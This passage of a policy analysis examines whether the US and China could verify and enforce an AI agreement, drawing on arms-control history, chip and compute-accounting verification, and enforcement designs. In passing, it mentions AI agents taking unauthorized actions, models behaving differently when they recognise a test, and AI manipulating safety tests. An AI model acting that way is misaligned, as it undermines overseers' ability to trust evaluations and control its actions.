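| US: satellite licenses for China (2000) | Low | Yes | None | Weak in Congress | New sanctions blocked exports within a year |
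| US: Iran nuclear deal (2015) | High | Yes | Iran could expand enrichment | Weak. Republicans opposed it | The US left after less than three years |
| US and Moscow: ABM Treaty (1972) | High | Mostly | More missiles on the other side | Strong, then weaker | The US left after 30 years |
| US and Moscow: INF Treaty (1987) | Very high | Mostly | The other side could rebuild its missiles | Strong in the US at first | It lasted 31 years, but Russia cheated and the US left |
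| US and Moscow: New START (2010) | Very high | Yes, until inspections stopped in 2020 | More warheads on the other side | Enough to pass the Senate | Both sides roughly kept to the limits for most of its 15 years |
| US and Moscow: Incidents at Sea (1972) | High | Yes, by the ships involved | Retaliation at sea | Strong in both navies | It outlasted the Soviet Union |

Promises held up fairly well when they were precise and breaches were easy to see. The four agreements with Moscow all lasted at least 15 years. But the Iran deal and the Phase One purchases were just as easy to check, and both failed within three years. Penalties don't reliably predict which commitments will hold either. Science cooperation lasted for decades even though a government had little to lose by leaving, while China's missile trade continued despite repeated sanctions.

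Support at home fits the outcomes best. All six promises with weak support failed or fell short, although the Taiwan ceiling took ten years to do so. Promises with strong support mostly lasted, and the ABM Treaty ended after its support had weakened.

This pattern could easily be misleading. Support is the hardest column to fill in independently of the outcome, because a promise that failed tends to look unpopular in hindsight. The 15 cases are also too few to separate the causes, since four features rated only high or low would already allow 16 combinations. Most of the long-lasting agreements are with Moscow, so something about the US–Soviet relationship may explain why they lasted.

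The cases aren't a random sample either. Historians and officials write more about agreements that fail than about ones that work, and Nyarko's study alone covers almost 8,000 American agreements. Some of the outcomes are also disputed. The United States may never have broken its promise on Taiwan if Reagan's secret condition is valid, and China largely kept its 2000 pledge on missiles if a government isn't responsible for what its companies do.

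### Country, leader or type of promise?

Countries have often kept one promise while breaking another. Under Jiang Zemin, China largely stopped its nuclear cooperation with Iran while its companies went on supplying missile parts. The United States was still observing the INF Treaty's limits when it left the Iran deal. In each case, both promises fell under the same leader, so neither the country nor the leader can explain why it kept one and broke the other.

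A country's record may predict how a promise will fail better than whether it will fail. American promises have tended to end openly, when a new president leaves an agreement or Congress blocks what a president offered. Chinese promises have more often failed because China interpreted them narrowly and enforced them weakly. The comparison is uneven, because China has never signed a treaty with the United States limiting Chinese weapons, so nobody knows how it would behave under one.

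Leaders matter more in some political systems than in others. Renshon, Dafoe and Huth ran two survey experiments, one about a conflict between the United States and China. Participants judged a country's resolve mostly by its past actions, and less by those of its current leader. The leader's own record counted for more when the leader had more influence over the decision. This supports paying close attention to Xi's record, and to Trump's record on promises that never went to Congress. But the experiments measured only what people believed about a country, so they don't show whether either record predicts what it will do.

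A new leader can end a promise that has little support beyond the president who made it, as Trump did with the Iran deal. But he also renewed the science agreement in 2018 and has extended the trade truce with China, so his record is mixed too.

The type of promise is therefore the best predictor of whether a country will keep it, provided that "type" includes what each government gains by doing so. The country's leader is the second-best predictor, and matters more when the promise depends on one person's word. The country's general record is the weakest. The closest precedent for the AI incident channel is the history of US–China hotlines, which gives little reason to expect the channel to work in the first days of a crisis. The two countries have no close precedent with each other for a limit on training frontier models.

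## Could either side tell if the other broke an AI deal?

If the two countries agreed today to limit the training of frontier models, neither could reliably tell whether the other was cheating. Inspectors could start counting the chips in data centers almost at once, but learning to check what those chips are doing would take several more years of research and investment. Promises about the use of AI in nuclear weapons and other military systems will probably stay hard to check for much longer.

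Some analysts conclude that the United States should talk to China about AI but sign nothing. *AI Dialogue with China*, published by the free-market R Street Institute a week before the May 2026 summit, argues that a research program obeying a treaty would look the same as one breaking it. Counting a model's parameters, the numbers it learns in training, doesn't show what the model can do. AI has "no equivalent of naval tonnage", which navies could use to measure their ships.

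### Battleships and anthrax

R Street bases its warning on two treaties. In 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit the tonnage of their battleships. In 1934 Japan announced it was leaving, and then built without limits. R Street argues that the other navies had spent years planning around rules Japan no longer accepted.

This case offers little evidence about detection, because Japan left openly. Coe and Vaynman (2019) point out in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that battleships took years to build, usually in plain view, so spies and newspapers could monitor the treaty without inspections. Spies could miss a small excess, such as the overweight Japanese cruiser mentioned earlier, but the British navy was confident of noticing a large one. The naval treaties held down spending on large warships for more than a decade, but a deal that is easy to check can still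 collapse when one side no longer wants it.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a better warning. It bans these weapons completely but has no inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it while secretly building one of the largest biological weapons programs in history. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat. Washington suspected a violation soon after the leak, so R Street is not quite right to say that the countries obeying the treaty never saw the cheating coming. But Washington could not demand to see the plant, and it learned the program's true scale only after a Soviet scientist defected in 1989.

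Governments later tried to add inspections to the convention. The talks collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft, arguing that inspectors would probably miss violations and might expose American defense research and trade secrets.

### Why governments refuse inspectors

Coe and Vaynman think this kind of objection explains why arms control is rare. An inspection has to reveal enough to show whether a country is cheating, but it may also reveal secrets that would help a rival in a war or an arms race.

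In their model, one state can try to arm in secret while the other watches. Each attempt costs k and succeeds with probability p. If it hasn't succeeded yet, the other state detects it with probability q. S is what the two sides together save by avoiding conflict, and G is how much better off the cheater would be with the new weapon than after the deal collapsed. As in the earlier game, both sides multiply future payoffs by a weight d. A deal without inspections can hold if:

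d · [p + q(1 − p)] · S ≥ d · p · G − k

The left side is the most the cheater can lose, multiplied by the chance of losing it. The right side is the expected gain from cheating. Suppose d is 0.9, S is 1, G is 5.5 and k is 0.1. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, the other side must detect at least 38% of unfinished attempts. If the chance of success doubles to 20%, the other side must detect at least 99%. A technology that can deliver a large advantage quickly therefore needs much better monitoring.

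Inspections make violations easier to detect, but they also make the inspected state more vulnerable. If they reveal too much, the inspecting state may gain more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the deal. Sometimes no level of inspection is both thorough enough for one side and safe enough for the other.

In one of Coe and Vaynman's cases, Iraq had suspended its weapons programs by 1996 but kept obstructing international inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the security office that guarded him. He had reason to fear the inspectors, since the United States was trying to overthrow him and the CIA had penetrated their teams. American officials took his resistance as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. If China or the United States refused to open a data center to inspectors because it also served the military, the other side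 would find the refusal just as hard to interpret.

Better tools can sometimes let inspectors check compliance without exposing secrets. In the early 1980s, American negotiators proposed that inspectors under the INF Treaty could visit any missile site at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually decided they didn't want Soviet inspectors in their own factories either. They later proposed access to only one production facility, where a sensor would detect whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted ones.

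*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that the banned SS-20 missile and the permitted SS-25 looked identical from the outside, but inspectors could tell them apart with physical measurements. AI has no comparable test, since nobody can yet examine a model's internal workings and prove to every expert's satisfaction what harm it might do.

### Is AI too widely used to control?

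Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, studied 24 military technologies, assessing whether outsiders can distinguish each one's military uses from its civilian ones and how widely the armed forces and the economy use it. Inspectors need to look more closely if military and civilian uses look alike, but a close look exposes many unrelated secrets if the technology is widely used.

Long-range missiles became easier to control when the superpowers began putting them in underground silos, which looked nothing like the launch pads for space rockets. Nuclear plants are harder to judge, because the same equipment can make reactor fuel or bomb material. But nuclear technology has few other uses, so countries could let inspectors in without exposing the rest of their armed forces. Cyber weapons, drones and modern biotechnology are both hard to tell apart from civilian technology and too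 widely used to inspect without exposing other secrets. Vaynman and Volpe call this a "dead zone", where almost no agreements exist. The main exception is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has well-known flaws.

They expect AI to fall into the dead zone too and call the obstacles to controlling it insurmountable. They suggest regulating behavior instead, since outsiders can see the effects of an action more easily than a capability. For example, two countries could ban AI-assisted attacks on power grids. But nobody would detect a violation until the damage was done, and the 2015 hacking agreement showed how hard it can be to prove who was responsible and why.

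The forecast is most convincing for rules that apply only to military AI. A limit on all large training runs would not require inspectors to know a model's purpose, because a civilian run above the limit would break the rule too. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option from the 1930s, when the great powers could have banned all mechanized vehicles, including civilian ones. That would have been easier to check than a ban on tanks, but it would have badly hurt their economies. A limit on training would also hold back models meant for medicine or business, so governments would accept one only if they greatly feared frontier AI.

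### What inspectors could count

Chips are the closest thing AI has to naval tonnage. Few companies can make the best ones, and training a frontier model takes thousands of them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) describes chips and data centers as the only input to AI research with a notable physical footprint. R Street is right that size is a poor guide to what a model can do, especially as better algorithms get more out of the same chips, but tonnage was also an imperfect guide to a battleship's fighting power. A limit on computing power could still work if the two countries lowered it as algorithms improved.

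In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) recommend tracking chips from the factory onward instead of relying on searches for secret data centers. Inspectors would visit declared sites, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none were removed. They could start immediately if governments let them in.

Checking what the chips are doing is harder. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that an inspector standing next to a computer can learn almost nothing about its work without special tools. One answer is compute accounting, in which auditors tally how chips spent their time. Suppose a data center has 10,000 chips, which can do 21.6 million chip-hours of work in 90 days. If auditors confirm what the chips did for 20 million of those hours, 1.6 million remain unexplained. If the agreed limit on a training run is 5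 million chip-hours, the unexplained time is too short for a forbidden run. Auditors would have to add up the unexplained hours at every site, so a country with many data centers would need to account for nearly all of its chips' time.

Auditors could confirm the records by re-running parts of the declared work. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes doing this in a neutral data center that both countries build and guard together. The operator would hand over a cryptographic commitment, a short code that ties the operator to specific data without revealing the data. Later, software in the neutral data center could check that the operator had supplied the same data and that the work had followed the rules. The other country would see only the result of this check, according to an article in Lawfare. This method is the digital counterpart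 of the INF sensor, and if it worked, it would ease the conflict between openness and secrecy that Coe and Vaynman describe.

### Six kinds of evidence

No single verification method is reliable enough for a high-stakes deal. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), proposes six largely independent layers of evidence. These layers would cover only projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months, so most research and business would not be inspected.

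| Layer | What it could reveal | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Which programs and data a chip used | Some exist, but they need much stronger security |
| Devices that read traffic between chips | Whether the traffic matches the declared work | Could be added to existing chips after more research |
| Power meters and other sensors | Whether the declared work adds up to the chips' total activity | Could be added to existing chips after more research |
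| Whistleblower programs | Secret projects or false records | Could start with little preparation |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistencies in official accounts | Could start with little preparation |
| National intelligence | Undeclared sites and activity | Already in use |

Adding layers raises the chance of detecting a violation. If each layer has a 30% chance of detecting one and the layers are fully independent, three layers have a 66% chance and six have an 88% chance. The high-stakes deal in the earlier game needed 67%. Real layers would overlap somewhat, so the combined chance would be lower.

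False alarms add up in the same way. If each layer wrongly signals a violation in 2% of years, six layers will produce at least one false alarm in about 11% of years. The two governments would therefore need to agree that a single warning leads to a closer look rather than ending the deal.

### Ready now or years away?

In 2024 Scher and Thiergart judged that the vast majority of the verification methods they examined needed years of research. In July 2025 Harack and colleagues concluded that governments could not yet verify rules on what data centers compute, but could after five years of serious effort, which would mean mid-2030 if work had started at once. The researchers expect new chip features to take several years, while separate monitoring devices might need only months of focused work. They also warn that little of this will happen without political will.

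Some engineers are now testing verification ideas that were mostly proposals in 2024. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, a 2026 post by a hardware engineering company, describes a pilot system for re-running AI work on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, is testing methods on H100 servers, while a government-funded team tries to defeat them and publishes the failures too. Amodo has a business interest in the field, and a few racks are much smaller than a national network of data centers.

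Export controls may speed up the development of ways to verify an AI deal. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines methods for checking where chips are, who is using them and for what, and finds that all of them could be in place in about a year. It suggests that the same methods could help monitor future AI agreements. But they are meant to help American officials control American exports. A reciprocal deal would also have to cover Chinese chips and let China check data centers in the United States.

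China already distrusts American monitoring technology. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected tracking features in the H20 chip, which Nvidia denied. Harack and colleagues see such distrust as a general problem with security features inside chips, because a buyer can't inspect an advanced chip's whole structure without destroying it. Simpler devices outside the chip would be easier for both countries to examine or build together.

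Some Chinese experts nevertheless want to start inspections. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong (2026) of Tsinghua University argues that Cold War rivals agreed on inspections before they trusted each other, and that China and the United States should do the same. Dong also complains that American institutions write most of the safety standards for American companies' products. On this view, Beijing would have to help design the tests before it accepted their results.

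On 24 November 2026, Chinese and Western researchers published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which discusses verification approaches based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. They judge that the methods "vary in maturity" and that practical arrangements acceptable to both countries still need research, testing and talks with officials and companies. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, has recommended that Washington use its AI dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures.

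### Which promises could be checked today?

The table applies Harack and colleagues' ratings to the promises made so far and to some that might follow. The entries on testing before release and on research are rougher estimates.

| Promise | Main evidence | Checkable now? | After about five years of serious work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear use | Doctrine, intelligence | Very little | Still limited |
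| Humans in major military operations | Conduct of operations, intelligence | Very little | Still limited |
| Exchange of testing methods | The methods themselves | Yes, within political limits | Yes, within political limits |
| Reporting of AI incidents | Victims, outside testers, whistleblowers | Only for incidents that become visible abroad | Perhaps |
| Testing before release | Records, repeated tests | Partly | Better, if the tests themselves improve |
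| Limit on large training runs | Chip counts, records of chip use | No, apart from counting chips | Yes |
| Limit on AI research | Interviews, whistleblowers, code reviews | Hardly | Uncertain |

**Nuclear and military decisions.** Neither government will let its rival examine the systems that control its nuclear weapons, because what the rival learned could help it disable them. Detection may matter less here than elsewhere, since each government has its own reasons not to let a machine start a nuclear war. The promise on other military operations is more worrying, because a commander might gain a real advantage by letting AI act without waiting for a human, and the other side would probably never know.

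**Incident reporting.** The AI incident channel is easy to test, but a withheld report is hard to detect unless outsiders find the incident on their own. Dong notes that in August 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute reported 19 unauthorized actions by agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models. There is also no agreed definition of an "incident." The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the United States still had no settled definition of a reportable "critical" cyber incident four years after Congress passed a law requiring companies to report them. The US and Chinese governments, as rivals, are unlikely to agree on a definition of an AI incident any faster.

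**Testing before release.** The Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends that the two countries share methods for testing whether models can discover new pathogens or evade human control. Each side could try the methods it received but would not know what the other had held back. A promise to test every frontier model before release would be harder to check, because inspectors would need to know that the developer had tested the same model it released and had reported the results honestly.

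Confidential computing, which some Nvidia chips already support, could let both sides run an agreed test without seeing the model. But Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips are secure enough against a determined government. Dong adds that models may behave differently when they recognize a test, so one good result proves little. Companies are also sensitive about outside testing. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #82* that OpenAI and Anthropic nearly agreed in 2026 to test each other's public models.

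**Limits on training and research.** *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict AI training and research. The researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. The limit on training is the most promising of the ambitious ideas, because training is a large physical activity and the two governments could start by counting chips while engineers finished the other verification methods.

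Research leaves much less visible evidence. Scher cites an estimate that developers needed fewer than eight advanced chips to come up with about half of the algorithmic innovations in two well-known models. Checks would therefore depend mainly on information from people. There are probably thousands or tens of thousands of researchers who can advance frontier AI, few enough for interviews and whistleblower rewards to be useful, though AI systems are taking over more of their work.

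Scher also suggests short-notice inspections like those in the Chemical Weapons Convention. The convention lets any member demand an inspection of any site in another member country, but no member has ever done so.

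## What could enforce an AI deal?

Inspectors who find a forbidden training run can report it, but they can't stop it. A court probably couldn't either. In 1986 the United States ignored an International Court of Justice ruling against its support for rebels in Nicaragua, and China rejected the 2016 South China Sea ruling. Both countries can veto penalties in the United Nations Security Council. Enforcement would have to come from the two governments, perhaps with help from others.

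### When does a penalty deter?

A penalty deters cheating only if a government can expect to avoid it by complying. Let b be the chance that a government suffers the penalty after cheating, c the chance that it suffers the penalty even though it complied, and L the loss. The penalty's deterrent value is:

(b − c) · L

Suppose China would gain 5 from cheating and lose 10 from the penalty. If b is 80% and c is 10%, the deterrent is 7, which is more than China would gain. But if Washington is likely to tighten its chip rules half the time even if China complies, c rises to 50% and the deterrent falls to 3. Washington would then need a penalty of almost 17 to prevent the same breach. Chinese limits on rare earths would likewise deter the United States less if Beijing might impose them even when the United States has kept its word.

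A record of reversals therefore weakens a threat even when nobody doubts that the government can carry it out.

### Substitutes for a court

The simplest response to a breach is to match it, as the United States did in 2023 when Russia stopped sharing data under New START. Matching works well for incident reports, because a government that stops receiving them can stop sending them. It works less well for a limit on training. The cheater may have a head start, and if Washington agreed to the limit because it thought such training was dangerous, resuming the training would endanger Americans too. Matching is also a weaker deterrent when governments often reverse policy, because a government that expects its partner to leave in two years anyway loses little if its own cheating ends the deal early.

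Releasing benefits in stages gives each side something to lose at every step. The 1981 settlement of the Iran hostage crisis shows how enemies can do this. The United States moved almost $8 billion of frozen Iranian assets into an Algerian-controlled account at the Bank of England. Algeria released the money once the hostages had left Iran, so neither side had to rely on the other to pay.

If no third party holds the benefits, the recipient has to trust the giver. China lost its access to American satellites when Congress changed the rules, and Iran lost its sanctions relief while it was complying. Even permission to buy something may bring no benefit. *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan 2026) reports that chips Washington had licensed for sale to China were still not reaching buyers there in September 2026, although Beijing's reluctance to approve purchases may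 be part of the reason.

Restrictions can also return automatically. Under the UN resolution endorsing the 2015 Iran deal, any participant could report a serious breach, and the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A veto therefore could not protect Iran. When the Trump administration tried to use this rule in 2020, nearly all the other Council members objected that the United States had already left the deal. Britain, France and Germany used the rule in 2025, but China and Russia refused to recognize the result. An automatic rule removes the need for a new decision, but governments still have to apply the penalty. A country that has left a deal may also lose the right to enforce it.

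Linking an AI deal to trade in chips and rare earths would let each side punish violations quickly and painfully. China needs advanced chips, American manufacturers need Chinese rare earths, and in 2025 both governments used these dependencies to win concessions. But Washington can't threaten to cut off chips that it already refuses to sell, and repeated threats lose force as each side looks for other suppliers. Linkage could also allow a dispute over soybeans or Taiwan to end the AI deal.

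Other countries could add pressure, since Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea make chips or chipmaking machines that AI companies need. But they are close to the United States, and many in China see the US-led approach to AI as an exclusive system of rules and alliances, according to China-US Focus. Beijing would doubt that these countries would punish an American breach. Past reversals could also discourage countries from joining a penalty, because they would look foolish if Washington or Beijing then traded it away.

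### Would a wider American lead make China comply?

McGuire argues that China will not accept real limits in an AI safety agreement, or abide by them, as long as it thinks it can catch up and does not fear reprisal. He considers three policies: Washington could relax export controls and hope for good faith, wait for an AI disaster to change Beijing's mind, or apply "maximum pressure" by closing every gap in its chip controls. He recommends the last, which he thinks could widen the American lead from eight months to 18 or 24. He estimates that China will produce only about 2% as much AI computing power as American firms this year. He expects that once China is far behind, it would welcome even modest limits on American AI, and would comply with a deal for fear that the United States would use its superior models to detect cheating.

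There is some precedent for an arms buildup leading to a deal. NATO began deploying new missiles in Europe in 1983 and the Soviet negotiators walked out, but four years later Moscow signed the INF Treaty banning such missiles on both sides. By then, however, the Soviet Union had a new leader with his own reasons to want a deal. The treaty also took four years to reach, which is a very long time in AI.

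McGuire's argument is weakest on what would hold the United States to a deal. If the United States were two years ahead, it would have little to fear from Chinese retaliation, so Beijing would be signing a deal that only Washington could enforce. McGuire also says that any agreement today would be impossible to verify, so his plan depends on American models becoming good enough to detect Chinese cheating.

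Pressure might also make Beijing less willing to sign. According to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), Chinese state television published two conditions before the September talks that many observers took as Beijing's own. The talks had to separate genuine security threats from technological competition, and Washington had to show that any rules applied equally to American companies. A campaign to widen the American lead would, almost by definition, fail the first condition.

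The 2015 hacking agreement was also reached under US pressure, as McGuire could point out, but Washington held back its sanctions once Beijing agreed. McGuire wants to keep export controls out of the talks and tighten them whatever China does, which means a high c in the formula above. His policy might weaken China, but it gives China little reason to expect a reward for complying.

### Can brakes work without trust?

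Shlomit Wagman, a former chair of the risk group at the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering, thinks the US and China can cooperate on AI without trusting each other. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026), she proposes that they agree on when to slow AI development instead of how fast it should go. They would list warning signs, such as AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate safety tests, or unusual jumps in computing power. If the signs showed that dangerous abilities were approaching faster than safeguards, both countries would slow or pause specified work. She accepts that perfect verification is impossible, and wants cheating to be detectable and to leave the cheater worse off.

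*I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing* (Wagman, 2026) describes a system of penalties modeled on finance, in which expert panels would judge both companies and governments by results. Those that complied would gain trust and market access, and a coalition such as the G20 would impose increasing penalties on those that didn't. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) works in a similar way. Its members review each other's laws, and banks become wary of any country it lists as a risk. More than 120 countries have adopted its rules on cryptocurrency.

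The model has worked less well on great powers. The FATF has listed Turkey and South Africa for closer monitoring, but never the United States or China. *Weak US AML rules leave financial system vulnerable to criminals* (Appel, 2026) reports that the FATF and two other international bodies concluded in December 2026 that the United States was not doing enough to stop money laundering and terrorist financing. Banks can't easily avoid American customers, and AI companies would find it just as hard to avoid American chips or the Chinese market.

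Agreeing on warning signs in advance would prevent some disputes, but most of the signs appear inside companies, where the rival government can't see them. Jumps in computing power are the main exception. At least one sign may already have appeared. The Center for American Progress notes that a leading laboratory has said its models are helping to build their successors. The restrictions would also take effect just when another few months of work might bring a decisive lead, so the temptation to cheat would be greatest when the deal mattered most.

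### A draft with stronger penalties

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's 2025 draft agreement, by Scher and colleagues, describes enforcement in much more detail. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took an estimated 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, more than the ban would allow. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s would have to be kept in a monitored facility.

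Under the draft, a government accused of cheating would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If inspectors were called in, it would have to open the suspected site within 24 hours. An executive council, initially just the United States and China, could then demand that the offender give up AI hardware, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, the draft allows "Protective Actions", which include sabotage by hackers and military strikes on data centers.

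The draft's weak point is that an inspection needs the council's consensus, so either country could apparently block an inspection of itself. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes within 12 hours to stop it. Two countries could copy this by letting an inspection proceed unless both objected.

The draft's ultimate threat, a strike, is also hard to believe when both sides have nuclear weapons. The examples Scher and colleagues cite are attacks on Iraq and Iran, neither of which could answer with nuclear weapons. The draft asks governments not to treat a justified strike as a provocation, but no Chinese or American leader could count on the other to react that way.

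Under the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues, a country could leave with 12 months' notice but would have to hand over or disable its large AI chip clusters. A government determined to leave would probably refuse, so Scher and colleagues also mention stronger options, including switches that would let each country permanently shut down the other's chips. These would make the penalty almost automatic, but each government would have to give its main rival the means to cripple its AI industry in a crisis. They acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist.

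### Doing without enforcement

Other analysts propose cooperation that needs no enforcement. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment recommends "AI safety in parallel" in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026). Each country would make its own systems safer for its own reasons, and the two would exchange information about risks and tests. Sheehan treats binding agreements as a bonus. He would end the talks if China offered safety measures only in exchange for chips, because safety work done grudgingly would be of little use.

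Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander take a similar view in a Brookings article. They point to the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. The two presidents negotiated when to announce the policy, but neither country made its restraint depend on the other's. They also warn against using safety talks to make China restrict its open-source models, because Beijing would see this as a backdoor attempt to weaken its companies.

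This approach survives reversals better than any other, because a government that wants a safeguard for its own protection will keep it no matter who leaves the talks. But it does little to secure measures that are worth taking only if the rival takes them too. Treasury Secretary Bessent said in September that the United States could not pause AI development "because the Chinese won't pause". Better information about Chinese safety tests would not answer that objection. Sheehan concedes that parallel work may not be enough.

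### A suspected breach in month eight

To see where an enforceable deal might fail, suppose the two governments agree to a two-year pause on training runs of more than 5 million chip-hours. That is about 7 × 10²⁴ operations on H100 chips running at 40% of their top speed. In return, Washington lets China buy a fixed number of advanced chips every three months. Inspectors have counted the chips at declared data centers and installed power meters, but they can't confirm what the chips are doing.

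Even this is optimistic. According to *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centers down.

At the start of month eight, American analysts notice a discrepancy at a Chinese data center with 10,000 chips. The company declared 3.6 million chip-hours of work in month seven, all of it answering users' questions, but the power readings suggest 6.5 million. The unexplained 2.9 million chip-hours are still below the limit of 5 million, but if they all went to a single hidden run, it would pass the limit in about 22 more days at the same pace.

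Washington knows there is a gap but not what caused it. The company may be training a forbidden model, training several small ones that the deal allows, or keeping poor records. If the company or local officials have hidden the work, as happened with the ozone-damaging gas CFC-11, Beijing may not know either.

Suppose analysts put the chance of cheating at such a site at 10% before the meters raise an alarm. The meters do so in 70% of cases where someone is cheating and in 5% of cases where nobody is. After an alarm, the chance of cheating is about 61%, so an accusation based on the alarm alone has about a 39% chance of being false.

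| American response | If the site is cheating | If it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Ask privately and wait | The run may pass the limit within about three weeks | Beijing can explain without embarrassment |
| Demand an inspection | Inspectors may catch the run in time | Inspectors clear the site but may see unrelated secrets |
| Stop the chip sales | China pays a price but may finish the run | China pays for a breach that never happened |
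| Resume American training | The United States limits China's head start | The United States breaks the pause over a false alarm |

An inspection is the best choice if it happens quickly. On the draft agreement's timetable, inspectors could arrive in about a week if the council agreed at once, two weeks before a hidden run passed the limit. The Phase One trade deal's dispute process could take 96 days, ending more than two months after the run passed the limit.

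Beijing then has to decide whether to let the inspectors in. If it has complied with the deal and expects chip sales to continue after a clean inspection, it has good reason to agree. But if it thinks Congress will stop the sales whatever the inspectors find, opening the site would expose its secrets and gain it nothing, so it might refuse even if it has complied.

A refusal is weak evidence of cheating. If a cheating government would refuse 90% of the time and an honest one with secrets to protect would refuse 50% of the time, a refusal raises the chance of cheating only from 61% to 74%. If Washington concluded that China was cheating, it would still have about a one-in-four chance of being wrong. American laboratories, meanwhile, are asking why they should stay idle while a Chinese rival may be training. Once an American laboratory starts a large training run, China has no reason to continue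 the pause, and the deal ends even though no one has proved a breach.

A rule agreed in advance might prevent this. Either side could require the other to switch off a suspected site for ten days while inspectors examined its records, and would pay compensation from a deposit if they found nothing. If renting a chip costs $2 an hour, switching off 10,000 chips for ten days would cost $4.8 million, a trivial amount for either government. The rule would need to limit the number of such demands so that neither side could use them to harass the other. A switch-off would also not help against an undeclared data center. Still, it would give both governments an option besides waiting or leaving the deal. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda 2026) includes avoiding worst-case thinking among the lessons of nuclear verification, and a cheap first step makes that easier.

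If the suspected site were American, Beijing would have less direct leverage over the chips, though it could slow rare-earth exports. The data center would belong to a private company, and the president might need a new law to let Chinese inspectors in. But American journalists and whistleblowers would be more likely than their Chinese counterparts to expose a breach. A president who ended the pause might also face some resistance at home. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) quotes an October poll in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast.

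### Which deals need the least trust?

How much trust a deal needs depends mostly on how much a country loses if it complies and the other cheats. The table starts with the designs that need the least trust.

| Design | What a country loses if only the other cheats | What enforcement would require |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing safety research | Very little | Nothing |
| Incident reports | Warning of some accidents | Stopping its own reports |
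| Exchange of testing methods | Some technical knowledge | Ending the exchange |
| Notice of large training runs | Secrecy about its own plans | Stopping its own notices, plus intelligence |
| Testing before release | Time, while rivals release sooner | Outside evaluators and a penalty such as lost market access |
| Warning signs and brakes | Months of progress at a critical moment | Access to companies, an agreed judge and fast penalties |
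| Limit on large training runs | Possibly a decisive lead | Constant monitoring, fast inspections and deposits |
| Limits on research or capabilities | Possibly a decisive lead, with less warning | All of the above, plus checks on researchers |

Publishing research on controlling AI needs almost no trust because it can be worthwhile even if the other side publishes nothing. The Center for American Progress argues that Chinese companies might build American safety methods into the open models they release, which would make everyone safer.

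Incident reports need a little more enforcement, since a government that files one may embarrass itself and get nothing back. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* suggests a reporting deadline of about 72 hours, similar to those in aviation and nuclear power. That deadline would suit a written report better than an emergency alert. Exchanges on testing carry a different risk, because a test for a dangerous ability can help a rival build it. Sheehan would accept an adversary having a technique that made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable.

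Giving notice of training runs is a natural middle step. In the gradual path that Scher and colleagues outline, countries would do this alongside yearly confidential reports on powerful systems and data center locations, well before any limits took effect. A country would gain little immediately from giving false notice, and rival intelligence agencies would have a specific claim to check.

Limits on capabilities are the hardest to agree on because governments want many of the capabilities they would give up. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* points out that dangerous uses of frontier AI, such as finding unknown software flaws to attack, often have military or intelligence value.

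Negotiators have faced a similar choice before. In early 1963, the Americans wanted seven inspections a year under a ban on all nuclear tests, and the Soviets offered three (Daley 2026, *Proving the Negative*). That summer they gave up on a complete ban and agreed to stop testing in the air, in space and under water, where each could detect the other's explosions without inspectors. Both went on testing underground for almost thirty years.
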